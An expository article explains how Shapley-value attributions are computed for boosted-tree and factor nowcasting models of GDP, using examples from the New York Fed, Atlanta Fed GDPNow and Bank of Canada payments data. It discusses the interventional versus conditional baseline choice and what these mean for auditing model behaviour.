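# Shapley attributions from economic nowcasting and their use in auditing large AI models

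## Nowcasts, boosted trees and Shapley values

A nowcast is an estimate of an economic figure for the present or the recent past, made before the official figure comes out. Economists nowcast gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces), inflation and unemployment, increasingly with machine-learning models that have no human-readable equation. They often explain a model's estimate using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

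The Shapley rule can be applied to anything with inputs and an output. An auditor could in principle use it to find which part of a prompt affected a large language model's answer, or which line of a loan application affected a credit score. Economists have an advantage over that auditor because they know something about what moves an economy, independently of any model, and can check the results against it. How useful that check is depends on what the Shapley values measure, which depends on a setting that the software fills in by default if the user doesn't choose one.

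### Why GDP needs an early estimate

Statistical offices assemble GDP from surveys, tax records and trade returns that arrive slowly, so they publish a quarter's figure well after the quarter has ended. They then revise it as fuller data come in. Central banks, finance ministries and investors have to act in the meantime, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025) reviews the methods they use to estimate current conditions. The need for such estimates was plainest in the 2020 pandemic, when official figures came too slowly to show the turning points. Policymakers followed the collapse and the recovery through mobility data and nowcasts such as the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow.

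A nowcasting model estimates GDP growth before the official figure is published, using series that come out sooner, such as industrial production, retail sales or business surveys. GDP growth is the target, the quantity the model learns to predict, and each indicator is a feature, one input to the model. Forty years of quarterly GDP data give 160 observations, and a modeller may have more candidate indicators than that. The indicators are published on different days, so on any given date some have a value for last month and others do not. Because the data are revised, a fair test has to use the right data vintage, meaning the version of each series that was available on the date of the nowcast. The indicators are also correlated, and in a recession most of them fall at once. This correlation causes most of the problems with Shapley values described below.

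No type of model performs best in all conditions. Attolico reads the literature as showing that dynamic factor models, which compress many series into a few common movements, roughly keep pace with machine learning in calm periods. In turbulent periods, boosted trees tend to retain useful signals longer, provided the modeller keeps them simple enough not to overfit rare episodes. When samples are short and noisy, the flexible models can do no better than a random walk, which carries the last value forward. They also bring what Attolico calls an "explainability debt", because an economist can read the coefficients of a linear regression but needs a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each feature contributed to one output, to interpret a boosted model.

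### How gradient boosting builds a prediction

A decision tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests. For example, it might test whether industrial production fell by more than 1 percent and, if so, whether retail sales fell as well. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, and every quarter that reaches a leaf gets that leaf's value as its prediction. At each step, the training procedure picks the feature and cut-off that most reduce the prediction error.

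One small tree is a crude predictor, and gradient boosting adds up many of them. Gonçalves and de Carvalho (2025), in *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, describe the sequence. The procedure begins with a single constant, which for squared error is the average of the target. It subtracts this prediction from the true value in every past quarter, fits a small tree to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. Then it computes the errors again and fits the next tree to those. After $M$ trees the prediction is

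$$F_M(x) = F_0 + \gamma \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x),$$

where $F_0$ is the constant, $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $\gamma$ is the learning rate, the fraction of each tree that the procedure keeps.

Suppose average growth is 2.0 percent and growth in one past quarter was 0.0, so the first error for that quarter is −2.0. If the first tree puts the quarter in a leaf with an average error of −1.5, and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction moves from 2.0 to 1.85, and the second tree fits an error of −1.85. For other measures of error, the procedure replaces the plain difference with the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, hence the word "gradient".

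The widely used packages modify this method. XGBoost adds a penalty for trees with many leaves and for large leaf values. LightGBM saves time by keeping every observation with a large error and only a sample of the rest. In both packages, the final model is a sum of many simple trees. Anyone can trace a prediction through the trees, but no one can see from them how much a variable mattered in total. Industrial production, for example, may appear in 200 of 500 trees, with different cut-offs and beneath different tests.

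### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley solved an abstract version of this problem in 1953. Several players earn something together, and each subset of them would have earned some known amount alone. How much of the total should go to each? For a model the players are the features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features treated as present while the others count as missing, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With $d$ features in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

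$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in the prediction from adding $i$ to the features already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

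Suppose a model nowcasts GDP growth from industrial production and retail sales. Its average prediction, with neither indicator known, is 2.0 percent. It predicts 1.0 percent when only industrial production is known, 1.6 percent when only retail sales are known, and 0.0 percent when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Industrial production | Retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, then retail sales | 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0 | 0.0 − 1.0 = −1.0 |
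| Retail sales, then industrial production | 0.0 − 1.6 = −1.6 | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The two values add up to −2.0, the whole distance from the average prediction to this one. That is the first of four properties which, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out, Shapley proved to hold together for this formula and no other:

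- Efficiency. The contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline output, here the average prediction.
- Dummy. A feature that changes the value of no coalition gets zero.
- Symmetry. Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same amount.
- Additivity. If a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes what this means for models: the values for a linear ensemble follow from the values for its members. A boosted model is such an ensemble of trees.

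The two-indicator case shows why these properties allow only one attribution. We can split the −2.0 into −1.0 that appears whenever industrial production is known, −0.4 that appears whenever retail sales are known, and −0.6 that appears only when both are known. Dummy and efficiency assign the −1.0 to industrial production and the −0.4 to retail sales. Symmetry divides the −0.6 equally between them. By additivity, each indicator's attribution is the sum of its shares, which is −1.3 for industrial production and −0.7 for retail sales. The general proof of uniqueness works the same way, splitting any game into one piece for each group of features.

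The remainder of −0.6 belongs to neither indicator alone, because it arises when both are weak and the model predicts a worse quarter than their separate effects would imply. Halving it is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but a bar chart of the Shapley values shows only −1.3 and −0.7, so readers cannot tell that there was any interaction.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula sums over every coalition of features, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so twenty indicators give more than a million. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of model predictions and proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates them by regression.

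KernelSHAP takes a sample of coalitions. For each one it runs the model with the missing features filled in from background data, and it records the output. It then fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature to those outputs, and the coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. The weights in the regression do the work. A coalition of size $s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

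so with ten features a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Two constraints pin the fit to the baseline output when no feature is present and to the actual prediction when all are. In the GDP example the regression has to choose two numbers that come as close as possible to −1.0 and −0.4 while adding up to −2.0. Least squares spreads the shortfall of 0.6 equally and returns −1.3 and −0.7 again.

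KernelSHAP works with any model because it only runs the model and looks at the outputs. However, it has sampling error and needs a great many runs, which becomes a serious problem when the features are pieces of text. Lundberg and Lee also restated the uniqueness result with three properties of their own and claimed that symmetry was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample, a rule that adds the features in one fixed order. This rule meets all three properties, but for a product of three equal inputs it can give nearly all the credit to the last one added. The correction does not affect the software, which computes the symmetric average anyway.

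Nowcasters who use boosted trees can compute Shapley values without sampling error using TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can handle one tree at a time and add up the results. Within a tree, a coalition affects the output only through the branches it opens, so the algorithm can track all coalitions at once as it moves down the tree. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every feature. On a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic values and more than three years for values that show the interaction of each pair of features, such as the −0.6 above.

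"Exact" here means exact for a given $v$, and TreeSHAP offers two versions of $v$. The path-dependent version follows both branches when it reaches a test on a missing feature, then averages the results, weighted by how many training observations went each way. The interventional version fills in missing features from a separate background dataset. According to the SHAP software's documentation, the current default is the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two economists using the default setting on the same model can therefore both report "SHAP values" but have computed different quantities, if only one of them supplied background data.

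For models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks, integrated gradients is a common alternative. It averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the method is a continuous relative of the Shapley value. Because it needs slopes, it does not work on tree ensembles.

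### What "missing" means

In the GDP example, the prediction with only retail sales known was 1.6. A trained model generally cannot run on retail sales alone, so something has to stand in for industrial production. This stand-in is the baseline, and it can be a fixed value or a whole distribution.

A simple example shows how much this matters. A model receives two inputs but uses only the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the case to explain, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the prediction is 1, compared with an average prediction of 0.

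Suppose first that we draw a missing $x_1$ from its own distribution, regardless of $x_2$. Then knowing $x_2$ gives no information about the output, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Knowing $x_1$ determines the output, so $v(\{1\}) = 1$. The Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

Now fill in a missing $x_1$ with its expected value given $x_2$. Since $x_2 = 1$ and the correlation is 0.9, that value is 0.9, and $v(\{2\})$ rises from 0 to 0.9. Averaging over the two orders gives

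$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\bigr] = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\bigr] = 0.45.$$

Almost half the credit has moved to an input the model doesn't use, even though the model and the data are unchanged. With correlation $\rho$, the input it does use gets $1-\rho/2$ of the credit and the other gets $\rho/2$, so the split approaches even as the two inputs become interchangeable in the data.

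Strictly speaking, this does not breach the dummy property, though it looks like it does. The property concerns $v$, and in the second calculation $x_2$ changes $v$ because it carries information about $x_1$. Most people want a guarantee about $f$, which Shapley's theorem does not provide. The theorem applies once someone has chosen $v$, and it gives no basis for that choice.

The literature calls the independent filling-in *interventional* or *marginal*, and the other *conditional* or *observational*. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight variants, including fixed baselines of zero or the mean and baselines that draw only on cases with a particular outcome. Even two fixed baselines can give different attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input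 gets one half. Against a baseline of (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all the credit because it is the only input that differs. Both answers are correct, because each explains a different comparison. A nowcaster faces the same choice when deciding whether to explain a weak quarter relative to the average of the past forty years or relative to the previous quarter.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version in causal terms. A model's inputs cause its output, so one can find out what an input does by setting its value and letting the others vary as they usually do, without letting them adjust to the new setting. Averaging over the other inputs in this way gives exactly the interventional $v$. The argument requires no theory about how the features affect one another in the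 world, because it concerns only the values given to the model. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional version were making it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar conclusion by testing the conditional version on real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten features, and the fitted model used three of them. The conditional method still gave non-zero credit to the other seven. It also gives all features equal credit, regardless of the model, when every feature value in a case occurs only once in the data, because any single value then identifies the case. Economic growth rates come close to this, since they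 are recorded to one or two decimal places over about 160 quarters. Analysts can avoid the problem by smoothing, which treats nearby values as equal, but the attributions then depend on how much they smooth.

They also object that the conditional version violates additivity, which would be a problem for ensembles of trees, but the violation in their example comes from changing the list of inputs. They explain each part of the model using only the inputs that part reads, and the whole model using all of them. If one uses the same list throughout, additivity holds in their example too.

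One argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version relies on unrealistic inputs. Because it fills in features independently, it runs the model on combinations such as collapsing industrial production and booming retail sales. No quarter in the training data looked like that, so a boosted model's prediction there depends arbitrarily on where its trees split. An attribution that averages over many such predictions is faithful to the model, but this has limited practical value because the behaviour it describes would never occur in use. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Aas, Jullum and Løland made this objection with risk management in mind, warning that strongly correlated features can receive implausibly large attributions.

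In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued that the choice depends on the purpose, and gave one example for each side. The first concerns applicants whom a bank has turned down for a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages, one at a time, and measured the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further when the ranking came from interventional values. This was bound to happen for a linear model, because the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output drops when the feature is set to its mean. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations with the same built-in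 advantage, scoring both versions against this quantity as the correct answer. These tests show what being true to the model means, but they would not persuade someone who wanted a different quantity.

The second example comes from cancer research, where the biology matters more than the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that keeps a few features and drops the rest. When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep only one, which can easily be the wrong one. Conditional values spread credit across the correlated genes, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by interventional values did. Nowcasters face a similar situation, with many correlated series and a model that selects some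 of them more or less arbitrarily.

An elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features during fitting, also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso when both were explained with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Anyone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

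The disagreement is sharpest over features that a model leaves out. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features. They suggested that conditional values could reveal when a lender excludes a protected characteristic but still uses it indirectly through correlated features, though they conceded that an ordinary correlation analysis can do so as well. Sundararajan and Najmi considered much the same case and warned that someone checking for fairness would see credit on the protected characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it. The conditional value measures how well the characteristic predicts the output,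 not whether changing only that characteristic would alter the output.

Researchers have not settled on a convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the common software default to the interventional version, but according to the documentation, they do so only when the user supplies background data. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP falls between the two. It reflects some of the correlation in the data because it uses the counts of training observations on each branch, but it still assigns zero to a feature that appears in no tree.

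It is also unclear how much the choice of variant matters to the people who read the results. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, make 3,735 case reviews with either one of the eight variants or no explanation. No variant made the participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. The study therefore rules out choosing a variant by asking users which explanation helped, though it gives little evidence about which variant describes the model best.

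### Two kinds of ground truth

The dispute arises because a "correct" attribution could match either of two things. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish them in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Ground truth about the target is knowledge of what drives the predicted quantity in the world, for example that a fall in factory output lowers GDP. Ground truth about the model is knowledge of which inputs change the model's output, whether or not the model is right about the world. An attribution's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the ground truth about the model.

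When a model has learned something false, an attribution that is faithful to the model will not make economic sense. Suppose a GDP model relies on a survey series that tracked growth during the training years only by coincidence. An attribution that ranks the survey first describes the model correctly but is absurd as economics. An economist who sees the chart may distrust the attribution method, even though it has revealed a fault in the model. An attribution that credited industrial production instead would look sensible and hide the fault. Checking attributions against economic knowledge therefore tests the model and the attribution method together, and a failed check does not show which one is wrong. Passing is not conclusive either, since an unfaithful method can produce a plausible chart.

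Conditional Shapley values depend on the model and the correlations among its inputs, not on the true outcomes, so they cannot show whether an input is related to the target. In the example with correlation 0.9, $x_2$ receives 0.45 even if neither input has any relation to it. In the leukaemia experiment, the method did well because the lasso had already found much of the signal. It would have credited a harmless gene just as readily if that gene were correlated with a causal one.

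An auditor needs ground truth about what the model does with its inputs, for example whether a credit model responds to an applicant's postcode or whether a language model's answer depended on a hint in the prompt. Knowing about the target helps afterwards, when the auditor has to judge whether relying on a given input is sound.

The direct way to obtain ground truth about the model is to change an input and observe what happens to the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a component as the output with it minus the output without it. These differences have to be compared with Shapley values carefully. In the GDP example, removing industrial production from the full set gives 0.0 − 1.6 = −1.6, and removing retail sales gives 0.0 − 1.0 = −1.0. The two add up to −2.6, although the prediction is only 2.0 below the average, because both include the full interaction of −0.6.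 The Shapley values of −1.3 and −0.7 describe the same model equally correctly. Interventions on real data also face the same difficulty as before, because a removed feature has to be replaced with something.

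## GDP nowcasts in the United States and Canada, where some drivers are known

Nobody has a complete list of what moved GDP in a given quarter, so nobody can check a GDP attribution line by line. But GDP's definition fixes how its components add up, and a few events, such as the lockdowns of 2020, were so large that nobody disputes the direction of their effect. These facts give partial ground truth about GDP. Some nowcasting models are also linear, so anyone who has the weights can work out exactly why an estimate changed. The weights give ground truth only about the model, and in the New York Fed's nowcast some of them have the opposite sign to the one GDP's definition implies.

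### The accounting identity

Measured by spending, GDP is

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M + \Delta V,$$

where $C$ is consumption, $I$ fixed investment, $G$ government spending on goods and services, $X$ exports, $M$ imports and $\Delta V$ the change in inventories, the goods that firms hold but have not yet sold. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, turn this into a formula for growth,

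$$g_t = \sum_k w_{k,t-1}\, g_{k,t},$$

where $g_{k,t}$ is the growth of component $k$ and $w_{k,t-1}$ is its share of GDP in the previous quarter, with a negative share for imports. Each term is a contribution to growth. Consumption makes up around 70 percent of US GDP, so growth of 2 percent in consumption contributes 1.4 percentage points. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, publishes the contributions along with GDP itself.

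The GDP accounts record each component's arithmetic contribution to growth, not what caused the growth, which limits their use as an answer key for feature attributions. The accounts subtract imports because the other components include spending on foreign goods. If a company imports servers worth a billion dollars, investment and imports each rise by a billion and GDP doesn't change. The accounts then show two large contributions of opposite sign from a single purchase. Something like this happened on a large scale in the third quarter of 2026. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton wrote that AI investment was still making a big contribution, but that much of the money was spent on imported goods, so the net contribution was more modest. The main difference from the previous quarter came from inventories.

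The official GDP figures that serve as the answer key also change after publication. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised it to 4.3 percent.

An economist can still use the identity to check the sign and rough size of an attribution to consumption or exports. But nowcasting models also use many indicators that are not in the identity, such as business surveys and payroll counts, and the economist cannot check their attributions this way.

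### Weight times surprise at the New York Fed

The New York Fed has published a nowcast since April 2016, with a two-year break after the pandemic upset the model. It uses a dynamic factor model, which treats each indicator as a mixture of a few common movements and some noise of its own:

$$y_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the indicator's average, $f_t$ are the common factors, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the indicator moves with them, and $e_{i,t}$ is the noise. GDP growth is one of the series. Before each data release, the model forecasts the value as $a$. When the actual value $b$ is released, the surprise $b - a$ changes the estimate of the factors, which changes the nowcast. For given parameters, every step is linear, so the release changes the nowcast by $c\,(b-a)$, where $c$ is a weight.

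A made-up example with one factor shows how the weight is calculated. Suppose the current estimate of the factor has a variance of 1, imports have a loading of 2 and a noise variance of 16, and GDP has a loading of 1. The Kalman filter, the standard updating rule, then raises the estimate of the factor by $2/(2^2 \times 1 + 16) = 0.1$ for each point by which imports exceed their forecast. Since GDP has a loading of 1, the weight on imports is also 0.1. It would be smaller if the import data were noisier.

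The bank's research blog gave a real example when it introduced the nowcast. In Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2016), the model's forecast for March payrolls was a gain of 184,600 jobs and the actual figure was 215,000. The surprise of 30,400 jobs, at a weight of 0.000098 per thousand, raised the nowcast by 0.003 percentage points. Most impacts are bigger than that. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for May 24 of that year covers a week in which the nowcast for the second quarter fell from 1.79 to 1.41 percent:

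| Release (monthly percent change) | Forecast | Actual | Weight | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses sold | −2.39 | −6.92 | 0.009 | −0.043 |
| Durable goods, new orders | −0.490 | −2.11 | 0.019 | −0.031 |
| Durable goods, shipments | 0.360 | −1.56 | 0.117 | −0.226 |
| Manufacturers' unfilled orders | 0.322 | −0.062 | −0.020 | 0.008 |
| Durable goods, inventories | 0.296 | 0.435 | −0.219 | −0.030 |
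| Revisions to earlier data | | | | −0.057 |
| Total | | | | −0.379 |

The impacts of the five releases are also Shapley values. The players are the surprises, and a missing surprise counts as zero, as if the release had matched its forecast. Each surprise adds the same amount to the nowcast whatever else came out that week, so its average contribution over all orders equals its impact. SHAP with this baseline would return the impact column.

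The decomposition explains the nowcast's fall of 0.38 points during the week, but not why the nowcast stood at 1.41 rather than at its long-run average. Over a whole quarter, the credit each data series gets also depends on the publication calendar. A survey that comes out early gets credit for information that factory data would have provided a month later. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that the weights on surveys start high and decline to zero by the end of the quarter, when the hard data are in. The published impacts use only the order in which the statistical agencies release their data, whereas a Shapley value for the whole quarter would average over all possible orders.

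Even exact weights do not settle how to split credit between correlated indicators. On May 15, 2019, industrial production and capacity utilization both came in well below forecast, with impacts of −0.251 and −0.299. The two series describe the same factories, so the nowcast lost 0.55 points on what was close to a single piece of news. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bank dropped capacity utilization when it rebuilt the model, because it was collinear with industrial production. Presumably industrial production now gets most of the credit that the two used to share, though the old and new attributions can each be right for their own model.

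The signs of the weights are harder to reconcile with the accounting identity, which subtracts imports from GDP. On May 9, 2019, imports had grown by 1.07 percent against a forecast of 0.724, yet the nowcast rose by 0.016 points. The table above shows the reverse problem for inventories, which count towards GDP but have a negative weight. O'Keeffe and Petrova averaged the weights in the bank's current model over 75 quarters and found that surprises in imports still raised the GDP nowcast, which they call a "counter-intuitive sign".

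As in the made-up example, the import weight is positive because Americans import more when demand is strong, so high imports raise the estimated factor, which raises GDP. The weight describes the model accurately and is also reasonable as a statement about the business cycle. It looks wrong only when read as an accounting entry, because GDP accounting subtracts imports. Attolico, reviewing explanation methods for nowcasts, lists "sign coherence" among the qualities to look for. Here, a method that gave imports a negative sign would pass that test but misdescribe the model.

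Since 2023, the bank has used a rebuilt model that lets the volatility of each series change over time and marks some observations as outliers, so that extreme values do not distort the factors. A new observation can therefore change the weights as well as produce a surprise. The bank reports the effect of the changed weights under "parameter revisions", along with the effect of re-estimating the model each quarter, and does not attribute either to a data release. In Almuzara and colleagues' reconstruction of past nowcasts, parameter revisions made up between 6 and 7 percent of the nowcast's movement in 2014–2019 and 19 percent in 2021–2022.

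Liberty Street Economics also reconstructs what the new model would have shown in the second quarter of 2020. The nowcast dropped to −143.1 percent in early May, when the April employment figures came out, then recovered to −36.6 percent, not far from the BEA's first estimate of −32.9 percent. The May figure is impossible, because output would be negative if it shrank at an annual rate of more than 100 percent. Yet the attribution was sound, since job losses had moved the estimate and were also the real news about the economy. An economist who judged the nowcast by its attribution would therefore have accepted an impossible figure.

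### Building GDP from its components

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow starts from the accounting identity for GDP. As the Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?* describes it, the model forecasts 13 subcomponents of GDP and adds them up in much the way the BEA does. Imports therefore enter with a minus sign whatever the correlations in the data. The model also uses a dynamic factor, but only to fill in monthly source data that are not out yet. Other equations, including "bridge" regressions that link monthly data to a quarterly component, turn the monthly numbers into the 13 forecasts. TABE's webinar slides, *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), describe this mix of methods as giving up some internal consistency in exchange for accuracy.

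GDPNow comes unusually close to offering an attribution that can be checked against a published answer. The Atlanta Fed releases the raw data and parameters in a spreadsheet and charts each subcomponent's forecast contribution to growth. After the BEA's first estimate comes out, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page also charts the error in each contribution. According to EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026), the final nowcast for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3 percent, only 0.1 points below the BEA's first estimate, though a full point below its second. The close match with the first estimate could come from 13 good forecasts or from several bad ones that offset each other, and only the component errors show which. Higgins (2014), who built the model, found that net exports and inventories were particularly hard to nowcast.

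Like the official contributions, these show which parts of GDP are growing but not why. Their accuracy is not direct evidence of how much any one data release moved the estimate.

O'Keeffe and Petrova tried to combine the two approaches. They kept a dynamic factor model for processing the data, used it to nowcast six components of GDP, and then joined those through the identity. The weights on import surprises turned negative, and the typical error was on average 15 percent smaller than in the bank's standard model. So the odd sign on imports accurately reflected the standard model, but it also pointed to something that model lacked.

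The first quarter of 2025 shows that an estimate's size matters as well as its sign. American companies were buying foreign goods ahead of expected tariffs, and imports jumped. On April 18, the standard model's nowcast was 2.58 percent and the component model's was −3.16 percent. The component model had subtracted 2.01 percentage points for January's imports and 0.36 for December's. But O'Keeffe and Petrova pointed out that unused imports go into inventories, which adds back what the imports subtracted. The quarter's inventory data had not yet come out. They calculated that the nowcast should have been −0.79 percent if stockpiling explained the whole import surprise.

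The official figure for that quarter is 0.1 percent in the data as of November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The standard model was about 2.5 points too high, the component model about 3.3 too low, and the version without the import surprises only 0.9 too low. One quarter can't settle which model is better, but it shows that an attribution can be exact for the model and have the sign the identity requires, yet still mislead anyone who concludes from it that imports were reducing growth by two points. Knowing about the tariffs helped avoid that mistake.

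### Canadian payments and a boosted model

Economists use SHAP on boosted models because these models have no table of weights. Chapman and Desai (2022) did this at the Bank of Canada in *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning*. Statistics Canada publishes monthly GDP six to eight weeks late, but Canada's two payment systems have complete records the day after a month ends. Chapman and Desai used the dollar value and number of transactions for each of nine payment streams, or 18 series in total. The streams included cheques and other paper items, debit-card purchases, direct deposits and large transfers between banks. After converting everything to year-over-year growth, they had about 200 monthly observations, from March 2005 to December 2020. They trained on the data to the end of 2018 and tested on the last 24 months.

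Their benchmark was a linear regression on consumer prices, unemployment, an index of financial stress, consumer confidence and the latest available value of the target. They then added the payment series and tried a dynamic factor model and five machine-learning models: an elastic net, a support vector machine, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They tuned these models on months drawn at random from a period that included the 2008 crisis, because ordinary validation would have used only calm years. For each validation month, they trained only on earlier months.

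Gradient boosting was the most consistent of the five. These are its errors for GDP on the test months, as root-mean-square errors in percentage points, next to those of the other models:

| Date of the nowcast | Linear benchmark | Factor model with payments | Boosting with payments | Reduction from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the month | 4.58 | 3.95 | 3.70 | 19% |
| First day of the next month | 3.97 | 2.98 | 2.43 | 39% |
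| One month later still | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.18 | 23% |

The headline result of errors 35–40 percent below the benchmark comes from the middle row, when the month's payments data are available but most official data are not. At that date, the reductions were 36 percent for retail sales and 41 percent for wholesale sales. At the other two dates, the reductions for the three targets ranged from 7 to 25 percent.

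Boosting accounts for only part of the reduction in error. In the middle row, the error fell by 1.54 points in total, and the factor model with payments data had already achieved 0.99 of that. The test also covers only 24 months, ten of them in the pandemic. For GDP, the error fell by 16 percent before March 2020 and 34 percent after. The figures in the table measure errors against revised GDP. In a separate comparison at the same date, the error was 2.61 against the revised figures and 2.92 against the first releases.

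For the GDP nowcast in the middle row, validation selected 1,000 trees with a depth of one. This detail matters a lot for the attributions, though Chapman and Desai make little of it. A tree of depth one makes a single test on a single feature. A sum of such trees is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature,

$$F(x) = F_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

and the interventional Shapley value of a feature is the height of its curve at the current value minus the curve's average height. There is no shared remainder to split, like the −0.6 in the two-indicator example earlier. Unrealistic combinations of inputs do no harm either, because the effect of one input never depends on another. Chapman and Desai credit the ability of machine learning to capture "nonlinear interactions", but this particular model cannot contain an interaction between two predictors. It can only bend the effect of each one.

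For a model this simple, SHAP is about as trustworthy as it gets, and anyone with the model's trees could draw the curves to confirm SHAP's output. Chapman and Desai fitted the model to the whole sample and averaged the absolute Shapley values. The value of cheques and other paper items came first, moving the GDP growth estimate by 0.6 points on average. The previous GDP figure came next, followed by unemployment, the value of large bank transfers and the total of all retail payments. The paper items also ranked first on two older importance measures that don't use Shapley values.

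In months of low or normal growth, payments made small contributions that rose roughly in line with their own growth. When paper payments grew or fell by more than about 10 percent, their contributions became large, and falls counted for more than rises. From March to December 2020, the influence of paper items increased further, along with that of debit-card purchases, pre-authorized debits and total payments, while the previous GDP figure lost most of its importance. This makes economic sense because, in a sudden collapse, a GDP figure from two months earlier no longer reflects current conditions.

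### What a correct attribution for April 2020 would look like

Chapman and Desai also broke down the estimates for individual months. Most payment series pushed the estimate up in February 2020, and most pushed it down in March. For April, they report that all predictors made strong negative contributions and drove the estimate to its lowest value.

April 2020 is a useful test because we know why one of the payment streams grew that month, and so can ask what its attribution should have been. The stream carries direct deposits, which include wages and government benefits. In 2008 it shrank along with the economy. In April 2020 it grew while GDP collapsed, because the Canadian government began paying benefits to people who had lost income in the pandemic.

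The attribution to benefits should not be negative if it is read as a description of the economy, because the benefits were a response to the collapse, not a cause of it. The accounting identity leaves them out of $G$ because the government isn't buying anything with them. They reach GDP only when people spend them, so any effect they had was to make April less bad.

The sign of an attribution that is faithful to the model depends on which months the model was trained on. Up to March 2020, deposits had fallen in the one severe recession in the data. A model trained on those months would probably have raised its nowcast in response to the surge in deposits, so the attribution would be positive. An economist could have recognized the benefit payments behind the surge and lowered the nowcast. A model whose training data included the pandemic could instead produce a lower nowcast itself. If unusually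 fast growth in deposits occurs only in months when GDP collapsed, one tree can isolate those months and give them a low value. The attribution is then negative. This makes sense as detection, since emergency benefits are a sign of an emergency, but it would be absurd to conclude that the benefits lowered GDP.

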